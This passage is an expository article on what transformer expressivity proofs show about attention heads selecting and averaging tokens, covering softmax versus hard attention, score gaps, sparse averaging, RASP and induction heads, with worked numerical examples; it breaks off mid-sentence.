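# What Transformer Expressivity Proofs Show About Selecting and Averaging Tokens in Context

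## How attention works and what an expressivity proof claims

A transformer is a neural network that converts a sequence of symbols into vectors, mixes those vectors over several layers and produces an output, such as a yes-or-no answer or the next word of a text. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and it now underlies essentially all large language models, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Its central operation, attention, can select some of the symbols and average their vectors.

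A network's expressivity is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Much of what theorists know about expressivity comes from constructions, in which they choose all the weights by hand and prove that the resulting network computes a given function. These proofs don't show whether training would produce such weights.

### Attention as a weighted average

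The input is a sequence of tokens, which in practice are words or fragments of words. The context is the tokens that the network can use when it produces an output. An embedding table maps each token to a vector of d numbers, and the network adds a position code, a second vector that depends only on the token's position. Without the position code, attention ignores the order of the tokens.

The vectors then pass through the layers, each of which has an attention part that moves information between positions and a feed-forward part that works on each position separately. The feed-forward part multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds constants, sets negative entries to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds constants again. Each part adds its result to its input vector, so later layers can still use what earlier ones computed.

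In the attention part, three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To compute the output at one position, the network takes that position's query and forms its dot product with the key of every token. This gives the attention scores s₁, …, sₙ. The softmax function converts them into attention weights,

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)),

and the output is w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ, where vⱼ is the value vector of token j. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of value vectors whatever the matrices are. (The standard formula also divides each score by the square root of the key's length. Hand-written weights can absorb that fixed rescaling, and the example below leaves it out.)

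Suppose the tokens are *cat ran dog slept*, and the matrices give nouns the key (1, 0) and verbs the key (0, 1). The last token, *slept*, has the query (2, 0), so its scores are 2 for each noun and 0 for each verb. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the four exponentials add up to about 16.78, and each noun receives 7.39/16.78 ≈ 0.44 of the weight.

| Token | Key | Value | Score | Softmax weight | Softmax weight, query tripled | Equal split among top scores |
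|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.440 | 0.499 | 0.5 |
| ran | (0, 1) | (5, 2) | 0 | 0.060 | 0.001 | 0 |
| dog | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 2 | 0.440 | 0.499 | 0.5 |
| slept | (0, 1) | (9, 6) | 0 | 0.060 | 0.001 | 0 |
| **Output** | | | | (2.60, 2.24) | (2.01, 2.00) | (2, 2) |

The plain mean of the two nouns' values is (2, 2). The first output differs from this because the verbs still get 12 percent of the weight. Tripling the query raises the nouns' scores to 6 and widens the score gap, the difference between the scores of the tokens to be selected and those of the others. The verbs' share then falls to a quarter of a percent. If the query and key matrices are zero, all scores are equal and the head returns the mean of all four values, (4.5, 3). *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built components, gives this recipe for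 a uniform average.

Each attention head has one set of query, key and value matrices. A layer usually runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs. Causal masking restricts a head to the current token and those before it by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its exponential zero. If *dog* had the query (2, 0), a causal mask would remove *slept* and leave weights of 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. Decoders, the transformers that generate text, use this mask, while encoders, which typically classify a whole string, don't.

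### Softmax and hard attention

Softmax gives every unmasked token a weight above zero, so no token gets a weight of exactly one unless it is the only one available. This complicates proofs about exact tasks such as arithmetic or bracket matching, so many theorists replace softmax with hard attention, which gives weight only to tokens with the highest score. Unique-hard attention gives all the weight to one such token and breaks ties by position. In the example, it returns the value of *cat*, (1, 0), if ties go to the leftmost token, or that of *dog*, (3, 4), if they go to the rightmost, but it cannot return their mean. Average-hard attention splits the weight equally among all tokens tied for the highest score, as in the last column of the table.

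Kolaitis and Sengupta note that only softmax is in wide practical use. Average-hard attention is its limiting case, as Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) explain in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express*. As the temperature, a number that divides the scores, goes to zero, softmax approaches an equal split among the top scorers. A temperature of one third has the same effect as tripling the query. Unique-hard attention is further from practice. Theories built on it imply that transformers cannot take a majority vote among bits, but Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small softmax transformers that do so, even on inputs longer than those in training.

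One can in principle carry a hard-attention proof over to softmax by multiplying queries and keys by a large enough constant, as *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes. The size of the constant depends on the score gap in the original network, which may shrink as the context grows, and on how many other tokens can take up weight. The resulting spread of weight in long contexts is called dispersion. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) proved that softmax can approximately reproduce any average-hard network with the same weights, provided that the temperature is somewhat below the score gap. The temperature may therefore have to change with the length of the input.

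### The form of the claim

In sparse averaging, each position holds a data vector and a list of q positions, and the correct output there is the mean of the data vectors at the listed positions. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, count a network as approximating this task to accuracy ε if, for all inputs, even the worst position has an error of at most ε. Their positive results, like most in this literature, then take the following form:

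> There is a setting of the weights such that, for every input of length up to N, the error is at most ε.

An expressivity proof claims that a single setting of the weights keeps the error within ε on every input. The claim does not involve data, a training procedure or how often an input occurs, and a network that is right on 99.9 percent of inputs does not satisfy it. A construction gives one such setting, or a family of them, but training may end at different weights. An impossibility theorem is the negation, that every setting of the weights produces an error above ε on some input. It therefore applies to trained networks too, but the bad inputs may be rare, so a trained network can still do well on typical ones.

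A proof that some transformer can do a task means little unless it limits the transformer's size. There are finitely many token sequences of any fixed length, and Altabaa and colleagues point out that a large enough model may simply memorise a lookup table. Informative theorems therefore bound the number of layers and heads, the length of the vectors and the number of bits per number, though the bounds differ from paper to paper. Sanford and colleagues limit the attention part but let the feed-forward part compute any function of a single position's vector, which gives it more power than it has in a real network. With a fixed number of bits, equal weights of 1/n on n tokens round to zero once n is large enough, so many proofs let the number of bits grow like log n.

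The meaning of "error" also varies between proofs. Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a softmax transformer for it in 2022, but Yang and colleagues explain in their work on simulating hard attention that the difference between its accepting and rejecting outputs shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. The construction is correct if an output only has to fall on the right side of a threshold, but not if the two outputs must stay a fixed distance apart. A later layer may need that distance to use the result.

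### One network for all lengths, or one for each

The claim above fixes a maximum length N. It can be extended to all lengths in two ways. In the weaker version, for every N there is a network that works up to length N, but the weights may differ for each N. In the stronger version, called uniform, one network works for every N.

The weaker version can be true and useless. Suppose a network must accept a string of n ones exactly when the n-th program on a numbered list of computer programs eventually halts. No algorithm can decide this for every n. But for any single n, one of two trivial networks is correct: one that always accepts or one that always rejects. So a suitable network exists for each n, although nobody has a general method for finding out which one it is. Strobl and colleagues give the general argument for families of Boolean circuits, and the *Cookbook* warns that transformer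 constructions can have the same problem if there are no limits on how they depend on length.

Less extreme cases are common. For example, some hand-built heads that look up a position by its number need position codes that lengthen with N. Strobl and colleagues point out that if the weights depend on N, anyone who learned such a network from data would have to learn a different one for each maximum length. The *Cookbook*'s convention is to let position codes and numerical precision vary with the length, to state how the number of weights grows with N, and preferably to require that a program can compute the weights quickly.

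Every real model has a maximum context, but Strobl and colleagues argue that results for unbounded length still matter because the maximum keeps growing and some of the limits proved for unbounded length already show up in practice at modest lengths.

### Three questions to keep apart

Expressivity concerns whether some setting of the weights computes the function. Learnability concerns whether a specified training procedure and amount of data produce such a setting. A third question is whether the trained network stays correct on new inputs, especially inputs longer than any in its training data, which is called length generalization.

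A softmax transformer can express parity, as Chiang and Cholak's construction proves, but training can fail to learn it. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers could not even fit their training examples. With 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings, training accuracy ranged from 49.7 to 59.1 percent across five runs, while guessing gives about 50. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why learning fails on long inputs. For a randomly initialised transformer, there are almost surely many input strings on which flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged, whereas every flip changes the parity. The paper proves that parity is unlearnable once the input is long enough.

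Transformers can learn a task at a given length without generalizing well to longer inputs. In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, small transformers learned to match brackets with limited nesting at every length up to 256 when trained at that length. When trained only on strings up to length 32, they had limited success on longer ones.

Across the 19 tasks and seven theories, predictions that a task is hard were more reliable than predictions that it is easy. This is roughly what we should expect, since a prediction of "easy" often rests on a construction that training may not find. But a correct prediction of "hard" can have the wrong explanation. Several theories predict that parity is hard because their model of a transformer cannot express it, while the failure to fit the training data suggests that the cause is optimisation.

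### One function, two sets of weights

Even when a trained network computes the same function as a construction, it may do so differently. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) studied the task of replacing each token by the number of times it occurs in the sequence. For A B D D B B, the answer is 1 3 2 2 3 3. They describe two strategies that each solve the task perfectly.

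Relation-based counting uses attention to select the tokens identical to the current one. The sequence gets an extra start token, and attention gives a high score to that token and to every match. If these scores are far enough above the rest, a token that occurs c times splits its attention almost equally among c + 1 places, so the start token receives a weight of about 1/(c + 1). This weight is about 1/4 for B, 1/3 for D and 1/2 for A. A single hidden unit in the feed-forward part can compute the count from this weight.

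Inventory-based counting gives every token the same weight instead of selecting some of them. If the embeddings are mutually perpendicular, the average contains each letter's share of the sequence: 1/6 for A, 3/6 for B and 2/6 for D. At a position that holds B, the layer adds B's own embedding, which brings the B component to 1.5. The feed-forward part has one hidden unit per letter, which subtracts 1 from that letter's component and sets negative results to zero. Only the B unit stays above zero, at 0.5, and multiplying this by the sequence length of 6 gives 3, the number of Bs.

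The two networks' outputs are identical on sequences of six tokens but differ on a sequence of twelve that contains three Bs. The inventory network still multiplies by 6 and gets 1.5, while the relation-based network again produces a weight of about 1/4, as long as its score gap is wide enough to keep the additional tokens negligible.

The strategy that networks learned in training depended on their architecture. Softmax networks without a start token came close to perfect accuracy only when the feed-forward part had at least about as many hidden units as the alphabet had letters, which fits the inventory strategy. With a start token, some networks succeeded with far fewer hidden units. Where both strategies were possible, Behrens and colleagues could not determine whether the networks used one or combined them.

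Looking inside a network may not show which algorithm it uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a small feed-forward network trained on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. Two different algorithms each matched the network's internal activations perfectly, and there were 159 distinct ways to make these matches in total.

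## Selecting and averaging tokens with one attention layer

Most constructions reuse a small set of attention heads, each of which selects certain tokens and averages their values. The recipes below come from *The Transformer Cookbook*.

### Simple heads

An attention head with zero query and key matrices computes a uniform average of the values. With a causal mask, it gives position i the mean of the first i values. The head can also represent a count c as the fraction c/n of a sequence of length n, as in inventory-based counting. Theorists usually store counts as fractions because a transformer with bounded position encodings cannot compute unbounded numbers.

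A second head marks the first token. The position code is −1 at odd positions and +1 at even ones, and the value is the negative of the code, so the values are 1, −1, 1, −1, … A causally masked uniform average of these values gives 1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5, 0, … The feed-forward part then applies a ramp that is 0 up to 1/3 and 1 from 2/3 upwards, which leaves a 1 at the first position and a 0 everywhere else. This head is exact under softmax, and the same weights work at every length. Another uniform head that averages the marker gives 1/i at position i.

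In an index lookup, each token holds a number t, and the head has to return the value at position t. It therefore needs a score that is highest at position j = t. Four position codes achieve this:

| Position code for j | Length of the code | Score gap between position t and the runner-up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot: a 1 in entry j, zeros elsewhere | N | 1 | Code is as long as the maximum context |
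| Random signs | order of log N | at least 1 − ε | Maximum context fixed in advance |
| Layer-norm hash of (j, 1, −j, −1) | 4 | shrinks rapidly as positions grow | Needs very large multipliers under softmax |
| Quadratic: (2j, −j²) | 2 | 1 | Entries grow like j² |

With one-hot codes, the query is the code for t and the key is the code for j. Their dot product is 1 if j = t and 0 otherwise.

Position codes can be shorter if their entries have random signs. Each position gets a vector of m entries, each +1/√m or −1/√m at random. A code's dot product with itself is exactly 1, and its dot product with a different code is the average of m random values of +1 or −1, so it is usually close to zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the absolute value of this second dot product exceeds ε with probability at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs of positions,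 so once m exceeds 4·ln(N)/ε², some choice of signs keeps the dot product of every pair of different codes between −ε and ε. For ε = 1/4, 443 entries are enough for 1,000 positions and 885 for a million.

The layer-norm hash uses layer normalisation, a standard transformer component that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Normalisation turns (j, 1, −j, −1) into a vector of length 2 whose direction depends on j. The score is then four times the cosine of the angle between (t, 1) and (j, 1), which is largest when j = t. Multiplying all four entries by a common factor does not change the normalised vector, so a head can use t/i and 1/i, the fractions that uniform averaging produces. However, the angles between neighbouring positions become tiny, and the score gap between positions 99 and 100 is about 0.00000002.

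The quadratic code uses the key (2j, −j²) and the query (t, 1), so the score is 2tj − j² = t² − (t − j)². The score peaks at j = t and is 1 lower at the two neighbours and 4 lower two positions away.

If several tokens tie for the top score, average-hard attention splits the weight among them. To select only the last one, we can add a bonus of γ·j/n to the score of position j, where γ is the score gap. Any two bonuses differ by less than γ, so a lower-scoring token can't overtake a token with the top score. If the length n is not available, a bonus of −γ/j also works. Reversing the sign of either bonus selects the first of the tied tokens instead.

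Tie-breaking also lets a layer retrieve the previous token with two causally masked heads. The first head gives all even positions the same high score, so at an odd position i the tie-break picks the last of them, i − 1. The second head does the same for even i with the odd positions. The feed-forward part then keeps the first head's output if i is odd and the second's if i is even.

### Selecting and averaging as a program

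These heads can be described compactly in RASP, a small programming language designed to mirror the operations of a transformer (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021, *Thinking Like Transformers*). A RASP program manipulates sequences as long as the input. Elementwise operations, such as adding two sequences entry by entry, correspond to the feed-forward part. Moving information between positions needs only two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head.

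`select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition on key-query pairs, and returns a table of true and false entries. Row i marks the tokens that position i selects. `aggregate` takes this table and a sequence of values, and returns the mean of the selected values for each row. For example, with keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the condition "key is less than query", the first row selects one token, the second row two and the third row three. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, `aggregate` returns 10, 15 and 20.

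The uniform average is `aggregate(select(1, 1, ==), values)`, since the condition 1 = 1 is true for every pair. Reversing a string is an index lookup in which each position computes its own target:

`aggregate(select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==), tokens)`

RASP numbers positions from 0, so for the input "hey" the targets are 2, 1 and 0 and the output is "yeh".

To turn a program into a transformer, one places each `aggregate` in a layer after the layers that compute its inputs. This shows how many layers and heads are sufficient, but Weiss and colleagues do not derive the actual weights. They describe the attention scores that the weights should produce, which are strongly negative for unselected pairs and higher and similar to each other for selected pairs.

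The program and the network behave differently when a row of the table selects no tokens, which matters for later constructions. In the program, `aggregate` then returns a default value, normally 0. *Tracr* (2023), which describes a compiler from RASP to transformer weights, gives an example with the values 10, 20 and 30. The first row selects the first token, the second selects none and the third selects the first two, so the results are 10, 0 and 15. Softmax cannot produce that 0 directly because its weights always sum to one, so when no token fits the query, the head averages tokens that don't fit.

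The usual remedy is to add a token with value 0 that has the same attention score as the selected tokens, like the start token in relation-based counting. When no other token matches, the extra token gets nearly all the weight. RASP's `selector_width` operation, which counts how many tokens a row selects, also computes the count from the extra token's weight.

### How wide the score gap must be

Suppose a head should select q of N tokens. Let the selected tokens all have the score s and the others the score s − C, so that C is the score gap. The softmax weight of each selected token is

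exp(s) / (q·exp(s) + (N − q)·exp(s − C)) = 1 / (q + (N − q)e^(−C)).

The score s cancels, so only the gap matters. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei et al., 2024) uses the same formula to track how selection sharpens during training. The selected tokens get more weight than this if some unselected tokens score even lower.

If the values are 1, 4, 0, 2, 8, 3 and the selected positions are 2 and 5, the mean of the selected values is 6. With C = 5, e^(−C) is about 0.0067, so each selected token gets an attention weight of 1/(2 + 4 × 0.0067) ≈ 0.4934 and each of the others gets about 0.0033. The output is 0.4934 × (4 + 8) + 0.0033 × (1 + 0 + 2 + 3) ≈ 5.94.

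The four unselected tokens together have a stray weight, δ, of about 1.3 percent of the total. The output equals (1 − δ) times the mean of the selected values plus δ times the mean of the others, so the error is δ times the difference between the two means, which here is 0.0133 × (6 − 1.5) ≈ 0.06.

Solving for the gap that produces a given stray weight gives

C = ln( (N − q)(1 − δ) / (qδ) ).

For q = 3 and a stray weight of 1 percent, the required gap grows slowly with the context. But if the gap stays at the value for 1,000 tokens, selection breaks down:

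| Context length N | Gap needed for 1% stray weight | Stray weight if the gap stays at 10.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 12.7 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 15.0 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 17.3 | 91% |

Each tenfold increase in sequence length adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the required gap. A score is a dot product, so a wider gap requires longer queries, longer keys or both. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) includes a proof that transformers need large weights for sharp attention. With fixed weights and bounded position codes, the gap has an upper limit, so by the formula the attention weight of each selected token approaches zero as N increases.

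For lookups over at most N tokens, the *Cookbook* scales the queries until the gap in attention scores is ln(8N), which is about 9 for 1,000 tokens. If all values are 0 or 1, the output is then within 1/4 of the correct value, so the feed-forward part can round it.

The quadratic lookup does better because most wrong positions score far below the target. If we multiply its scores by 5, the two neighbours are 5 below the peak, the next two are 20 below and the next two 45 below. The wrong positions then get about 1.3 percent of the total weight at any sequence length. More generally, Yang and colleagues' work on simulating hard attention proves that if scores drop by at least γ with every step away from the peak, the error is at most 4e^(−γ) times the largest value. However, the position code has to contain j², which reaches a million at position 1,000.

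Breaking ties under softmax requires a larger multiplier, because the bonus alone must create a wide gap between tokens that would otherwise score the same. Yang and colleagues add j/(2n) to each score and then multiply everything by 2γn. In the sentence *cat ran dog slept*, the nouns had scores of 2 and the verbs 0. With n = 4 and γ = 2, the multiplier is 16 and the four scores become 34, 4, 38 and 8, which gives *dog* 98 percent of the weight. The multiplier has to grow in proportion to n, or to n² if the head uses −1/j as the bonus because n is not available.

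Averaging several tokens is harder than retrieving one because the selected tokens must have almost equal scores. If one selected token scores 0.1 more than another, its weight is about 1.1 times as large. Multiplying all scores by 50 to separate the selected tokens from the rest would raise this ratio to e⁵, or about 148. The construction in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* avoids this problem because, for each query, either a single token has the top score or all the top-scoring tokens carry the same value, so retrieving any one of them is enough.

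### Averaging an arbitrary subset

In the sparse averaging task, Sanford and colleagues write the i-th input as a triple (zᵢ; yᵢ; i). Here zᵢ is a data vector with d′ entries and length at most 1, yᵢ is the set of q positions to average, and i is the token's own position. The set can differ from one position to the next, and the head has to compute all the averages at once.

Their network first applies a function φ to each token separately and then runs one attention head. The value of token j is zⱼ. The keys and queries must put a weight of about 1/q on each position in yᵢ and almost none elsewhere.

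If the key of position j is the one-hot code of j and the query is the sum of the codes of the positions in yᵢ, the score is 1 for positions in yᵢ and 0 for all others. However, these keys and queries need N entries each. Sanford and colleagues use random signs instead, so that the key of position j is a code uⱼ with m′ entries of ±1/√m′.

With these codes, adding up the codes of the subset no longer works, because their small overlaps make the scores unequal. Four codes with four entries each show the problem:

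- a = ½(1, 1, 1, 1)
- b = ½(1, 1, 1, −1)
- c = ½(−1, 1, 1, 1)
- d = ½(1, −1, 1, 1)

Using the sum a + b + c as the query to select a, b and c gives a a score of 2, b and c scores of 1.5, and d a score of 0.5. Multiplying these scores by 10 would make the weight of a 148 times that of b or c. The query (0, 1, 1, 0) instead gives a, b and c a score of exactly 1 and d a score of 0.

The general method is to choose a query code w that is a weighted sum of the subset's codes and gives each of them a score of exactly 1. This requires solving q equations for the q unknown coefficients. If U is the matrix whose columns are the subset's codes and **1** is a column of q ones, the solution is w = U(UᵀU)⁻¹**1**. Multiplying w by Uᵀ gives **1**, as required. Wang and colleagues use this vector as their query code.

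The scores outside the subset must also be low. For this, the proof uses restricted isometry and orthogonality, which means that small groups of codes behave almost as if they were perpendicular. If two groups share no position, and one has up to q codes and the other up to 2q, then a weighted sum of the first and a weighted sum of the second have a dot product of at most 1/4 of the product of the lengths of their coefficient vectors. The squared length of a weighted sum of up to q codes is also within 25 percent of the squared length of its coefficient vector. Random sign vectors can satisfy both conditions for all such groups at once if m′ is at least a constant times q log N.

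The coefficient list of w therefore has length at most 4√q/3. Suppose that q positions outside the subset all scored above some number r. The dot product of w with the sum of their codes would then be more than qr. But the property limits this dot product to 1/4 × 4√q/3 × √q = q/3, so r is less than 1/3. Fewer than q outside positions can therefore score above 1/3.

The proof removes these exceptions using a lemma from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals from few measurements. It subtracts from w a second vector that has the same scores as w at the exceptional positions and scores of 0 on the subset. This may create new exceptions elsewhere, but their scores are smaller. The proof repeats the correction for these, and the corrections shrink quickly. The resulting query code has length at most 2√q, and its score is exactly 1 for every position in the subset and between −1/2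 and 1/2 for every other position.

Finally, the head multiplies the query code by α = 2·ln(4N/ε), rounded up to a whole number, where ε is the permitted error. This makes the score gap at least α/2, and so at least ln(4N/ε). For 1,000 tokens and ε = 0.01, α is 26 and the gap is at least 13. By the score-gap formula, each of the q selected tokens gets a weight within ε/(2q) of 1/q, and each unselected token gets at most ε/(2N). Since no data vector is longer than 1, the total error is at most ε, with at most ε/2 from the selected tokens and ε/2 from the others.

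φ maps each token to a vector containing zᵢ, the scaled query code and the key code. The query, key and value matrices only copy the relevant entries. The embedding dimension m is d′ + 2m′, which is of order d′ + q log N. Sanford and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that this is close to the smallest possible dimension.

The numbers need few bits. The key codes consist only of signs and a common factor, so the query code is the main source of rounding error. Rounding it finely enough to change scores by at most ε/(4α) before scaling, and ε/4 afterwards, is sufficient, because each weight then changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). This takes on the order of log((q/ε) log N) bits. For q = 3 and ε = 0.01, that expression is about 11 at 1,000 tokens and 12 at a million (with a base-2 outer logarithm).

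### The version with unlimited precision

If numbers can have unlimited precision, the embedding dimension no longer has to grow with log N. Sanford and colleagues prove that a dimension of order d′ + q is then enough for any fixed N. The key of position j consists of the powers j, j², …, j^(2q) and a constant 1. These keys are the corners of a shape called a cyclic polytope. For any q of its corners, some flat surface passes through exactly those corners and has all the others on one side.

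A polynomial makes this concrete. To select positions 2 and 5, we can use the score

1 − (j − 2)²(j − 5)² = −99 + 140j − 69j² + 14j³ − j⁴.

The polynomial 1 − (j − 2)²(j − 5)² equals 1 at j = 2 and j = 5 and is lower everywhere else. Its coefficients form the query (140, −69, 14, −1, −99), and the key is (j, j², j³, j⁴, 1). Positions 1 to 6 have scores of −15, 1, −3, −3, 1 and −15. With the six values used earlier, the head returns 5.91, and multiplying the query by a larger constant brings the output closer to 6. For a single position t, the polynomial is 1 − (j − t)², which has the same shape as the quadratic lookup.

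However, the entries become very large because the construction saves dimension by storing more information in each number. For q = 3 and 1,000 tokens, the largest power is 1,000⁶, or 10¹⁸, which takes about 60 bits to write exactly.

### Selecting by content: Match2

Sparse averaging selects by position, but heads can also select by content. In Match2, another task from the same paper, the input is a list of N integers between 1 and M. The output at position i is 1 if the sum of xᵢ and some number in the list is a multiple of M, and 0 otherwise. One head with an embedding dimension of 3 solves this exactly for any N and M.

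The construction places each number xᵢ on a circle at angle θᵢ = 2πxᵢ/M. The query of position i is c·(cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ, 1), and the key of position j is (cos θⱼ, −sin θⱼ, 0). By the addition formula for cosines, their dot product is c·cos(2π(xᵢ + xⱼ)/M), which reaches its maximum, c, exactly when xᵢ + xⱼ is a multiple of M.

A blank token at the end of the sequence has the key (0, 0, 1), so its score is always c, the same as a match's. Its value is 0, while all other tokens have the value 1. If xᵢ has β matches, the blank token and each match get a weight of about 1/(β + 1), and the output is about β/(β + 1), which is at least 1/2 when there is a match. Without a match, the blank token gets almost all the weight and the output is close to 0. The feed-forward part turns anything above 1/3 into 1 and anything below 1/6 into 0.

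For M = 10 and the list 3, 7, 4, 1, 7, the number 3 matches both 7s. The two 7s and the blank token each get a third of the weight, so the output is about 2/3 and the answer is 1. The number 4 needs a 6, which is not in the list, so its output is close to 0.

Numbers that almost match score only slightly below c. A non-match scores at most c(1 − 1/M²), so the proof sets c = M²·ln(6N) to make the gap between a match and any non-match at least ln(6N). The dimension stays at 3, but the scores grow with the square of the number range, and each number needs on the order of log M bits.

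### What the proofs assume

The function φ can be any function of a single token. In Match2 it computes a sine and a cosine. In sparse averaging it does much more, converting each set of positions into a query code. Sanford and colleagues treat it as a look-up table that stores a code for every possible set. For q = 3, there are about 166 million sets in a context of 1,000 tokens and about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ in a context of a million. The embedding dimension does not measure the computation in φ.

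The paper justifies the assumption on the grounds that feed-forward networks can approximate very general functions and that the feed-forward parts of real models are large compared with the attention dimension. In the largest GPT-3 model, the context is 2,048 tokens, the attention dimension is 128 and the feed-forward dimension is 12,288. A table for triples of positions in that context would need about 1.4 billion entries. A compact φ may still be possible, since a program can solve the q equations directly instead of storing all the answers, but the proof does not bound the size of a feed-forward network that would do so. With one-hot codes the query is a simple sum, so much of the saving in attention dimension comes from moving computation into φ.

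Wang and colleagues avoid the question by supplying the query code as part of the input, and they simplify the task to a single set per sequence. For this version, they prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches a solution equivalent to the hand-built one.

Other assumptions matter less. The network leaves out residual connections, which add each part's input to its output, but Sanford and colleagues show how to include them. A random choice of sign codes works with positive probability, so suitable codes exist, but the proof does not construct a particular set. The codes and the multiplier α depend on the maximum length N, so the construction gives a family of networks, one for each N.

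The input format also makes the task easier, because every token comes with its position number and a list of the positions to average. Ordinary text includes no such lists, so a language model would first have to work out from the surrounding tokens which positions matter. This may take additional layers.

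## Selecting tokens by what came before them, with several layers

The token before a position can help show whether that position matters. If *Ada* has appeared twice in a text, followed by *Lovelace* both times, then *Lovelace* is a good guess for the next word when *Ada* appears again. An induction head makes this kind of guess by selecting the positions whose preceding token matches the current token and averaging the tokens at those positions. Catherine Olsson and colleagues described induction heads in trained language models in 2022.

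### The basic induction head

A single layer has trouble with this task because an attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions, and before the first layer the vector at position 4 contains no information about the token at position 3. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), which reviews and improves on earlier constructions, a one-layer network with one head needs an exponentially larger dimension than a two-layer one.

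In a two-layer transformer, the first layer can copy each token's predecessor into a separate part of that token's vector. Its attention head uses a relative position code, which depends on the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions, to give a high score to the token one position back.

In the second layer, the query is the one-hot code of the current token, the key is the code of the stored predecessor, and the value is the code of the token itself. The score is 1 if the predecessor matches the current token and 0 otherwise, and a multiplier widens this gap. For the sequence *a b a c a b a*, with a start token in front and a multiplier of 5, the last position computes the following weights:

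| Position | Token | Stored predecessor | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | start | 0.002 |
| 2 | b | a | 0.330 |
| 3 | a | b | 0.002 |
| 4 | c | a | 0.330 |
| 5 | a | c | 0.002 |
| 6 | b | a | 0.330 |
| 7 | a | b | 0.002 |

The output gives 0.659 to *b* and 0.330 to *c*, and the remaining 1 percent is stray weight on other tokens. With a larger multiplier, the output approaches 2/3 for *b* and 1/3 for *c*, the frequencies with which they have followed *a* so far.

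Without the start token, position 1 can attend only to itself under a causal mask, so the first layer records *a* as its own predecessor. The second layer then selects four positions instead of three and returns 1/2 for *b*, 1/4 for *c* and 1/4 for *a*. If the current token has not occurred before, no position matches, and the head returns each token's share of the whole context.

Theorists usually study induction heads on Markov chains, random sequences in which the next token depends only on the last k tokens. The network has to predict the next token of a chain whose transition probabilities it has never seen. A natural estimate, the conditional k-gram, looks for earlier places where the last k tokens occurred in the same order:

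estimate for s = (number of times s followed those k tokens) / (number of times anything followed them).

The induction head computes this ratio for k = 1. If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the optimal prediction instead uses Laplace's rule, which adds 1 to the count of each possible token. In the example, with an alphabet of three letters, this rule gives 1/2 for *b*, 1/3 for *c* and 1/6 for *a*, since *a* could still follow *a* even though it hasn't yet. The two estimates converge as the counts grow.

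### Matching the last k tokens

With k = 2, the same sequence leads to a different prediction. Its last two tokens, *b a*, occurred once before, at positions 2 and 3, and were followed by *c*, so the conditional 2-gram gives *c* a probability of 1. Matching more tokens is more specific but leaves fewer examples to predict from.

The second layer now has to compare k tokens at once. In the constructions that *What One Cannot, Two Can* describes, a head summarises several tokens in a single vector by averaging their one-hot codes with weights proportional to powers of 3. The summary v of the k tokens before position n is

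vₙ = (3·e(xₙ₋₁) + 9·e(xₙ₋₂) + … + 3ᵏ·e(xₙ₋ₖ)) / (3 + 9 + … + 3ᵏ),

where e(x) is the one-hot code of token x. The oldest token gets the largest weight. A second summary, u, covers the k most recent tokens up to and including position n:

uₙ = (e(xₙ) + 3·e(xₙ₋₁) + … + 3ᵏ⁻¹·e(xₙ₋ₖ₊₁)) / (1 + 3 + … + 3ᵏ⁻¹).

If the k tokens before position i are the same as the last k tokens of the sequence, vᵢ equals the final u. If they differ in any place, or stand in another order, the vectors differ too. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 for a match and less than 1 otherwise. In the example, the final u is ¼ *a* + ¾ *b*:

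| Position | Token | Two tokens before it | Summary v | Cosine with the final u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | start, start | start | 0 |
| 2 | b | start, a | ¼ a + ¾ start | 0.1 |
| 3 | a | a, b | ¾ a + ¼ b | 0.6 |
| 4 | c | b, a | ¼ a + ¾ b | 1 |
| 5 | a | a, c | ¾ a + ¼ c | 0.3 |
| 6 | b | c, a | ¼ a + ¾ c | 0.1 |
| 7 | a | a, b | ¾ a + ¼ b | 0.6 |

Multiplying the cosines by 15 gives position 4 about 99.5 percent of the weight, so the head returns *c*.

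The model must compute both summaries, u and v, before it can compare them. Nived Rajaraman and colleagues showed in 2024 that three layers with one head each are enough for any k. The first layer computes u, the second computes v, and the third compares them. Two layers are also enough if the first has two heads, one for each summary. *What One Cannot, Two Can* later proved that two layers with one head each are enough, because the feed-forward part between the layers can compute u from v.

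The two summaries cover almost the same tokens. To get from v to u, the network has to remove the oldest token, add the current one and rescale:

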